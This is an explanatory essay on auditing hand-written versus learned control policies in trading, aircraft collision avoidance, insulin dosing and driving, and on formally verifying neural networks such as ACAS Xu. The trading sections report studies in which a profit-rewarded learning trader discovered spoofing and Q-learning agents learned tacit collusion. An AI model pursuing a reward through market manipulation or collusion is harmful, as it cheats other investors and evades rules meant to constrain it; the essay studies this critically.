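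From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated the old code. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

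Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short positions of about $3.15 billion. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had built up evenly, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its main risk monitor depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits.

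Anyone at Knight with access to the code could have read it, but Knight never considered in its compliance reviews that the router might malfunction. The kind of coverage tool that aviation regulators require would probably have reported Power Peg as code that no test had run. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

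Limits at the last point before the exchange would have contained the loss just as well if the router had been a neural network. But somebody has to install them and check that they work, and firms still fall short. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of trading firms. *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, lists outdated documents, unclear ownership of controls and inconsistent testing records among the weaknesses. The FCA required two firms to attest formally that they were making progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

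### What supervisors say about learned algorithms

ESMA applies RTS 6 to learned algorithms, although the regulation doesn't mention AI. ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. The briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. Repeated retraining creates the same problem for an insulin controller.

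In many firms, a neural network predicts prices and conventional software turns the predictions into orders. ESMA wants firms, when they set their limits, to consider the full range of signals such a network might produce. It also infers from RTS 6 that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how they operate. That requirement only weakly supports the inference, since a compliance officer can understand in general how a network was trained without knowing why the algorithm made a particular trade.

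The EU AI Act doesn't currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so it adds little here. Other supervisors have mostly described the risks of AI. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a consultation report on AI in capital markets that listed uses and risks but set no standards. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval and that their reasoning could be hard to trace. The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on predictive analytics in June 2025, but the rule concerned conflicts of interest between firms and their clients and would not have set tests for trading algorithms.

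American banks have separate guidance for models. A 2011 letter, SR 11-7, made independent validation of models standard practice in banking. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance still recommends that independent experts challenge a model, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices.

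The guidance has an odd scope from an auditor's point of view, because it counts a neural network that predicts share prices as a model but excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. A router like Knight's might therefore fall outside the guidance even at a bank. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them too new. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October 2026 banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

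### When every order is lawful

Pre-trade checks test one order or one firm's running total, but some of the worst behaviour in markets exists only as a pattern of orders. For example, each order can pass all seven checks in spoofing, where a trader places large sell orders to make the price fall, buys at the lower price, and cancels the sell orders before anyone accepts them.

A learned policy can discover spoofing without being shown how. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd first put a hand-coded spoofer into a simulated market and trained a separate program to recognise its behaviour. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit, which learned spoofing as its best strategy. When Byrd used the recognition program to reduce the trader's rewards for spoofing, the trader stopped spoofing and stayed profitable, though it earned less.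 The method needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, so it offers less protection against new forms of manipulation.

Collusion is even harder to detect, because the pattern involves several firms. Market makers are traders who offer to buy and sell at any time and earn the gap, or spread, between their two prices. Suppose two of them share 1,000 trades a round at a spread of 4 cents, so each earns $20. If one undercuts to 3 cents, it takes all the trades and earns $30. But if its rival responds with 1 cent for the next three rounds and both earn $5 a round, the undercutter makes $45 over four rounds instead of the $80 it would have made by staying at 4 cents. Two algorithms that learn this will keep the spread wide without exchanging a message, and their customers will pay the wider spread.

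Most researchers have studied this with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each action it updates one entry:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. It usually picks the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

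In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had two such algorithms sell competing products. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, the algorithms typically reached 70% to 90%. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both returned to their earlier prices over several rounds, much as a cartel punishes a member that undercuts the agreed price. In the baseline case, profits fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

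Later studies applied the idea to securities markets. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2022), found that Q-learning market makers learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers but still charged more than the competitive price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated traders who know something about a share's true value. Competing traders would be expected to trade aggressively until the price reflects what they know, but these traders learned to hold back, and all earned more.

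Dou and colleagues found two ways that trading algorithms could come to avoid aggressive trades. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish a rival who traded too aggressively. In others, their learning was flawed. When an aggressive trade loses money by chance, the algorithm gives it a low score and stops trying it, so it never collects the data that would show the loss was bad luck. It does correct for lucky wins, because it repeats those trades and its estimate moves toward their true average return. If every trader has this bias, they all become too cautious. An investigator would find no threats or punishments in that market, but other investors would still lose money.

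There are serious objections to treating these results as a forecast. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, in a market where nothing else changed. At one round a second, that is about 36 trading days. This is less unrealistic for shares than for groceries, but real markets change within that time. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argued that the results depend heavily on the simulation setup and don't establish that Q-learning would collude in practice. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced apparently collusive prices to algorithms that explored too little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices moved much closer to competitive levels if the algorithm also updated its scores for prices it had not chosen.

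The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that in German markets with two or three competing stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour. The studies provide good evidence that learned traders can reach collusive outcomes without instructions, but only weak evidence of how often they do so on real exchanges.

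### What would count as intent?

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before it executes. With hand-written software, prosecutors can look for that intent in the specification. In the first criminal spoofing trial, in 2015, the programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy", and the jury convicted Coscia.

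Byrd's simulated trader had no such specification. Its designer rewarded it for profit, and a jury could not read a purpose from the network's weights. Investigators would have to examine what reward the people responsible chose, whether they tested for manipulation, and what they did when the surveillance system raised an alert. If a firm keeps running an algorithm after several warnings, that is fairly good evidence of its state of mind. There is much less evidence when a firm never checked for manipulation, which gives firms an incentive not to check.

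Regulators have two ways to act against a trading firm without proving intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, so an authority can act on the effect of the orders. Regulators can also punish a firm for lacking controls, as the SEC did with Knight, where nobody had meant to send the orders. Neither approach helps much with collusion, because competition law generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and two algorithms that separately learned to keep spreads wide may involve neither.

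### The four audit questions in trading

Auditors can trace each pre-trade limit to the firm's appetite for risk, but they usually cannot trace the algorithm's decisions to a requirement, because the rules do not require firms to link requirements to code. If the policy is learned, auditors may be able to trace its decisions only to the instruction to make a profit, which the policy could also follow by spoofing.

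Limits cap a firm's exposure even in untested situations, provided they cover every route to the market and nobody can bypass them. Knight had controls earlier in the process but too few after the router, where the faulty orders began. The limits do not restrict patterns across many orders, and a single firm's checks cannot detect collusion visible only in a comparison of several firms' trades.

High-frequency trading firms in the EU must record every order, keep the records for five years, and be able to identify the algorithm responsible. An investigator can therefore establish what an algorithm did. To replay a learned policy's decision, the investigator would also need the market data the policy received and its weights at that moment, but European Commission rules do not expressly require firms to keep old weights.

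Firms can change their trading algorithms without a regulator's approval. RTS 6 requires them to record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Those records might not have revealed the server Knight missed, because the technician's mistake was to leave it unchanged.

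## How much performance do hand-written policies give up?

In all four domains, auditors can check a hand-written policy more fully than a learned one. Accepting the weaker audit makes sense only if the learned policy performs meaningfully better. Measuring the difference requires testing both policies with the same information, available actions and situations. Few published studies come close to this. The best one is from aviation, but it compares hand-written rules with a policy that a computer optimised rather than learned from data.

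### Collision avoidance: rules against a computed table

At least 25,000 aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates Europe's air traffic. TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Its logic is a set of hand-written rules. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace it on airliners, gives the same advisories but uses a lookup table of numbers to choose between them.

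*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) outlines the rules that TCAS II follows. The system extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it calculates where a climb and a descent would each take its own aircraft, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves enough separation, for example 400 feet. Many more rules cover uncertain tracks and advisories that need to change partway through.

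Such rules work less well when people act in ways the programmers did not assume. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their TCAS advisory was to climb. The crew descended, the other aircraft also descended, following its own advisory, and the two collided, killing 71 people. The version of TCAS then in use could fail to reverse an advisory when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that engineers needed nearly six years to develop and validate version 7.1, although it contained only a few changes. In logic this large, each rule interacts with many others, so it is hard to predict how a change will affect collisions and alerts.

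To build ACAS X, engineers wrote down the problem and left a computer to work out the responses. They specified:

- the situation, as five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close;
- a probabilistic model of what happens next, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response;
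- the costs: a large one for a near-collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment when the aircraft pass and works backwards. For every situation and every advisory, including silence, it calculates

expected cost = cost of the advisory + Σ (probability of each next situation × lowest expected cost there)

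Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for an alert. One step before the aircraft pass, the chance of a near-collision is 3% with no alert and 0.5% with a climb advisory. The expected penalty is 30 points with no alert and 10 + 5 = 15 with the advisory, so the advisory is better. One step earlier, the other aircraft has a 20% chance of reaching that dangerous position and an 80% chance of ending up somewhere harmless. Waiting now has an expected penalty of only 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, less than the 10 for an immediate alert, so it is better to wait. A table calculated this way tends to produce later and fewer alerts than fixed thresholds do.

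In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the situation, a set of weighted possibilities, every second. It then averages the stored costs over these possibilities and selects the advisory with the lowest average. Some hand-written costs apply only at this stage, such as one that discourages descents near the ground.

ACAS X is therefore optimised rather than learned from data, although the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center's *ACAS X* and the FAA both describe it as using machine learning. Engineers used data mainly in testing. They simulated millions of encounters based on nine months of American radar recordings, then adjusted the penalties and calculated a new table.

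The engineers needed nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months, because the early tables minimised the stated costs in ways that no pilot would accept. The first table reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one simulated encounter, it would have given the pilot ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite, which amounts to a hand-written rule.

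### How much safer the table is

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better. Holland and her co-authors, who helped to develop ACAS X, published an early comparison on American encounters. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a later version with TCAS II version 7.1 on European encounters.

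| | Holland and colleagues | EUROCONTROL |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, TCAS II | 3.60% | About 4.9% |
| Risk ratio, ACAS X | 1.48% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Reduction in risk | 59% | 16–24% |
| Reduction in alerts | 59% (50% in one passage) | About 60% |

The two studies agree about alerts but not about safety. They used different encounters and different versions of ACAS X, so the reason the safety gain shrank is unclear. The European figure is probably the better guide, because it describes a more mature version and comes from an organisation that was advising a regulator. Other estimates are in a similar range. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions, depending on the set of encounters, and *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the gain at about 20%.

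TCAS II already removes most of the risk, so these percentages apply to the small risk that remains. In the European simulations, 3,835 near-collisions would have happened without any system. TCAS II, with a risk ratio of 4.9%, leaves about 188 of them, and ACAS Xa, with a risk ratio of 3.7–4.2%, leaves about 142 to 161. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near-collisions are actual collisions.

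ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS II was largest in encounters where one pilot ignored the advisory, as happened at Überlingen. It cut the risk in those encounters by about 47%. When both aircraft carried a system and both pilots obeyed, the risk ratio was below 0.2% for either system, and EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference, though TCAS II did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

The reduction in alerts also extended to some very close encounters. EUROCONTROL ran both systems on 86 such encounters from real radar data. TCAS II gave no corrective advisory in 2 of them and ACAS Xa gave none in 13, so ACAS Xa missed the European target of alerting in at least 95%. The working groups that set the standards accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts elsewhere, because the aircraft in the encounters without an advisory were converging very slowly and the missing advisories added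 little risk.

Regulators did not think the gap was large enough to require a change. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives ICAO's targets as a risk ratio of at most 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk by factors of about 8 and 62 respectively, or ratios of about 0.13 and 0.02, so the old rules already meet both targets. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) concluded that most of the benefits were operational and that the overall improvement was not proven well enough to justify a mandate. The European Union (2025) now accepts either system.

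Hand-written rules for collision avoidance therefore give up some performance, mostly by issuing unnecessary alerts. But the comparison is with responses that a computer worked out from objectives that engineers wrote, so it doesn't show how much they would gain by learning the responses from data.

### Insulin: a network that copies a formula

A University of Virginia team has tested a learned policy on patients, using a neural network trained to reproduce the doses of the university's own model-predictive controller. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* quotes Boris Kovatchev, director of its diabetes technology centre, calling this the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

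*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (Kovatchev et al., 2024) compared a neural-network insulin controller with the original controller in fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes. Each participant spent two consecutive 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each controller, in random order. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which matters because an insulin pump has a small processor and runs on a battery.

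A difference of one percentage point over 20 hours is 12 minutes. The crossover design makes such a small trial more informative because it compares each person with themselves. But fifteen people using each controller for 20 hours gives only 12.5 days of use per controller, far too little to compare rare events such as severe lows. The trial also could not have shown much benefit from learning, because a network trained to copy a controller succeeds by giving the same doses. The trial is good evidence that a learned policy can match a written one and run on cheaper hardware.

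A smaller pilot had the same limitation. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, Pryor and colleagues had six adults use their usual commercial system for a week and AIDANET, which doses insulin without being told about meals, for a week. AIDANET's network takes up 11 Kb of storage, against about 3,500 Kb for the algorithm it replaced, and 99% of its small doses were within 0.032 units of that algorithm's. Average glucose was 168 mg/dL with the commercial systems and 161 mg/dL with AIDANET. AIDANET differed from the commercial systems in more than its network, so the trial does not show that learning caused the improvement.

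Reinforcement learning could in principle beat the formula, because it optimises the outcome rather than copying anyone's doses. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control in People with Type 1 Diabetes*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023) trained policies on stored data and tested them only in simulation, on 30 virtual patients. The patients spent 65.3% of the time in the healthy glucose range, compared with 61.6% under the strongest alternative, without more episodes of low blood glucose.

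In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a learned dosing policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. However, the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital anyway because patients eat controlled meals and receive more attention. The trial shows that doctors can use a learned dosing policy on a ward, but not that the policy is better than the usual dosing rules.

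### Driving: how the rules won, and how learning caught up

In an open-loop test, researchers show a driving planner a recorded scene and compare the path it proposes with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so each action changes what it faces next. A small steering error can take the car to a position that no recording contains, and a planner trained on recordings may then make a larger error.

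This difference dominated the early results on nuPlan, a benchmark based on real driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, found that learned planners did best in open loop and rule-based planners did best in closed loop. Even a simple set of rules drove decently. These rules were the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from a car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

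acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed on an empty road, s is the gap to the car ahead, s* is the gap it should keep, and a is its maximum acceleration. For example, a car with a target speed of 20 metres a second is travelling at 15. It is 20 metres behind the next car and should be 24.5 metres behind. If a is 1.5 metres per second squared, the formula gives an acceleration of −1.2, so the car brakes gently.

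*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, based on this formula. PDM-Closed applies the formula at five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the next four seconds for each of the fifteen combinations, and follows the one with the best score. It scored 42 out of 100 for predicting the human driver and 92 to 93 for driving. A learned planner in the same paper scored 86 for prediction but only 50 to 54 for driving.

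PDM-Hybrid, which won that year's nuPlan challenge, included a neural network. But *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the network corrected only the distant part of the planned path, which limited its influence on the driving.

Rule-based planners may have had an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic followed a formula similar to theirs, as *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges. PDM-Closed also chose among its options using a score similar to the benchmark's. It never changed lanes, because attempts often ended in collisions and lost points. This would limit its use in a city, whatever its score, because it could not overtake a parked van.

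By 2025 the gap in driving scores between hand-written and learned policies had nearly closed. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, trained a network to generate paths like those of human drivers. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using a simple reward and 500 million simulated steps. The table gives closed-loop scores on the same standard set of nuPlan scenes, where other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or respond to the planner.

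| Planner | Recorded traffic | Responsive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, hand-written | 93 | 92 |
| Diffusion planner, learned | 90 | 83 |
| Diffusion planner with a hand-written refinement step | 94 | 93 |
| CaRL, learned | 91 | 91 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 94 | 80 |

The last row shows that the top scores have little room to improve. The path the human drove scores 94 in recorded traffic, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence about which planner is safer. (The replayed path does worse in responsive traffic because the other cars no longer move as they did when the driver chose it.) On a harder set of scenes, the diffusion planner beat the rules 76 to 65 in recorded traffic but lost 75 to 69 in responsive traffic.

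Learning at a much larger scale did better. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres, without human driving data. The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including nuPlan. Closed-loop training lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes, which networks trained only on recordings rarely get to practise.

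In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) tested planners on unusual situations such as accident sites and blocked lanes, and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could handle them safely. nuPlan also gives every planner a list of the surrounding vehicles and people, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* notes that researchers have demonstrated learned planners on real roads, but that deploying rule-based ones there remains a significant challenge. The benchmarks therefore don't show that car makers could go back to hand-written planners without losing anything.

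### Trading: almost no public evidence

The clearest public comparisons in trading concern how to split up a large order. A broker's cost is the difference between the price when the client decided to trade and the average price the broker obtained. In *A Reinforcement Learning Extension to the Almgren-Chriss Framework for Optimal Trade Execution*, Hendricks and Wilcox (2014) started with a standard formula that fixes how many shares to trade in each period, then trained a policy to raise or lower those amounts according to the current spread and trading volume. On South African shares, this reduced the cost by up to 10.3% on average.

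They tested the policy on historical data, in which other traders cannot react to its orders. Large orders move prices, and researchers have to guess by how much. A firm could compare the two algorithms by randomly assigning real orders to them. Large brokers probably do this, but they have little reason to publish the results, because a profitable method may stop working once rivals copy it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 published ways of predicting share returns and found that returns were 58% lower after publication. Researchers can also try hundreds of strategies on the same historical prices and publish the one that did best, perhaps by luck.

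Profit is an unreliable measure of performance. Byrd's simulated trader discovered spoofing and earned more with it than without it. If a learned algorithm makes more money than a written one, an auditor would want to know whether part of the gain came from prohibited behaviour.

### Does a readable policy have to be less accurate?

Machine-learning researchers argue more broadly about whether a model has to be less accurate for people to understand it. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls this necessary trade-off a myth. Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of them is likely to include a readable one. Readability can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can notice errors in it or in the data and fix them. *Interpretable Machine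 Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off.

Rudin makes this claim mainly about data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and accepts that some applications might need a complete black box. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that making a model sparse (limiting it to a few terms) almost always reduces its accuracy. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the trade-off as real partly because it considers this kind of simplicity.

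*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two studies with mixed results. On 16 classification tasks from drug research, Johansson and colleagues found that combinations of many models were more accurate than single decision trees or lists of rules, though the loss of accuracy from using the readable models was limited. A study of public-policy decisions found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability, and found that models designed to be readable were not inherently easier for people to understand.

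I think much of this disagreement is about what counts as readable. A list of five rules will often be less accurate than a neural network. A list of 500 might be as accurate, but few people could predict what those rules would do.

 

Predictive accuracy can be the wrong measure for a control policy. On the nuPlan driving benchmark, the planner that best predicted human drivers' behavior was among the worst at driving.

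Comparing TCAS II with ACAS X also suggests that readability depends on which part of a system an auditor examines. An engineer can read any single rule in TCAS II but struggles to predict how changing it will affect the whole system. ACAS X performs better, and its costs and model are still readable, although its table entries are not.

The policies in all of these comparisons worked from a few well-defined quantities, such as altitudes, glucose readings, prices or the positions of nearby cars. Rudin's argument is strongest with such inputs, and hand-written rules have the best chance of performing well. None of the comparisons required people to write rules for raw camera images, where the case for learning is strongest and a hand-written policy would probably give up the most performance.

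## Can a learned policy be proved safe or made readable?

To make a learned policy easier to audit without adding anything around it, engineers can use a computer to prove that the network never does certain things, or they can replace the network with something a person can read. Researchers have tried both on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

### Why engineers replaced a table with 45 networks

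ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second (a weak turn) or 3 degrees a second (a strong turn), or outputs "clear of conflict" when no turn is needed. Like the airliner version, it began as a table of costs, with entries for combinations of seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes and described concern that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it.

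Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. All 45 networks fit in less than 3 megabytes.

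It is unclear how well the neural networks imitate the ACAS Xu lookup table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the table entry by entry. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of the states where its advisory is no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where its advisory is a turn. Both findings could be right, because a weak turn instead of a strong one counts as a mismatch but may still prevent a collision. The networks are also an early prototype, so some of the mismatch may come from later changes to the table. An auditor cannot assume that evidence about the table also applies to the networks.

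### How a solver proves something about a network

To prove something about a network, engineers first write it as bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead;
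- its heading is at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees) from the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A solver then looks for an input that breaks the property. For example, suppose a network with two units controls altitude, and its input e is how far the aircraft is below the selected altitude, in hundreds of feet.

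a = max(0, e)

b = max(0, e − 1)

climb rate = 400a − 400b

The property is that the climb rate never exceeds 500 feet per minute for any e between −3 and 3.

The solver can first bound each unit separately. Here a lies between 0 and 3, and b between 0 and 2, so the climb rate is at most 400 × 3 − 400 × 0 = 1,200. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because a cannot be 3 while b is 0. The solver therefore splits each unit into two linear cases, one where the unit is off and outputs zero, and one where it is on and passes its input through unchanged.

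| Unit a | Unit b | Possible when | Climb rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | e is 0 or less | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | e is from 0 to 1 | 400e | 400 |
| On | On | e is from 1 to 3 | 400e − 400(e − 1) = 400 | 400 |
| Off | On | Never | – | – |

The climb rate never exceeds 400, so the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tested. If training had set the last weight to 300 instead of 400, the climb rate in the third row would be 100e + 300. It would reach 600 at e = 3, and the solver would return e = 3 as a counterexample.

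Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so any solver will probably be too slow on some of them. In practice, a solver can skip most of the combinations. Their solver, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample while temporarily letting units break the rule that a unit outputs the larger of its input and zero. It repairs these units one at a time, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units this way, the bounds it had calculated often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

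### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 of the 45 networks, and it timed out on the other four. Reluplex also took 11 hours to find a counterexample to another property, a case where a network's advice differed from the table's.

Researchers now compare solvers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three solvers settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Most of the leading solvers calculate loose bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor, split a unit or a range of inputs where the bounds are too loose, and recalculate.

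| Task | Parameters in each network | Time limit for each property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft from simulated camera images | 203,000 | 15 minutes on average | 60 of 60 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

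The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Across the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The share of problems a tool settles depends heavily on which problems people submit. The team that proposed the photograph task had removed the easy cases. On another set of 60 image problems, chosen partly because they were hard, the best tool settled 38.

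Many of the image problems concern robustness to small changes in the input, while other problems are closer to engineering requirements. For the part-wear networks, some properties require the predicted life to move in a particular direction when an input changes, and others require it to stay within a given range under stated conditions. In 2026 the competition introduced a new format for writing properties that allows a property to refer to more than one network. This could help with change control, because an auditor could use a solver to check whether a retrained controller ever differs from the old one by more than a stated amount.

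### What a proof leaves out

The most important limit is that proving what the network advises does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. In the property about the head-on intruder, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A solver can prove that the network advises a turn in this situation, but a turn of 3 degrees a second achieves almost nothing in that time. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the closed loop of the advice given in the preceding minute and how the aircraft respond to it.

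Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any could have started with the aircraft far apart. To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before feeding it to the networks. They then replayed any near-collision they found, using the original networks without the rounding.

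They usually found a real counterexample within a minute. In one counterexample, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input scale.

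Bak and Tran did prove, in 32 minutes, that the rounded version is safe when the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They did not run the original table on the same encounters, so the compression may not be to blame for the failures. When they randomly simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, they found only about seven near-collisions, all with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, while the backwards search found one at 964 feet per second.

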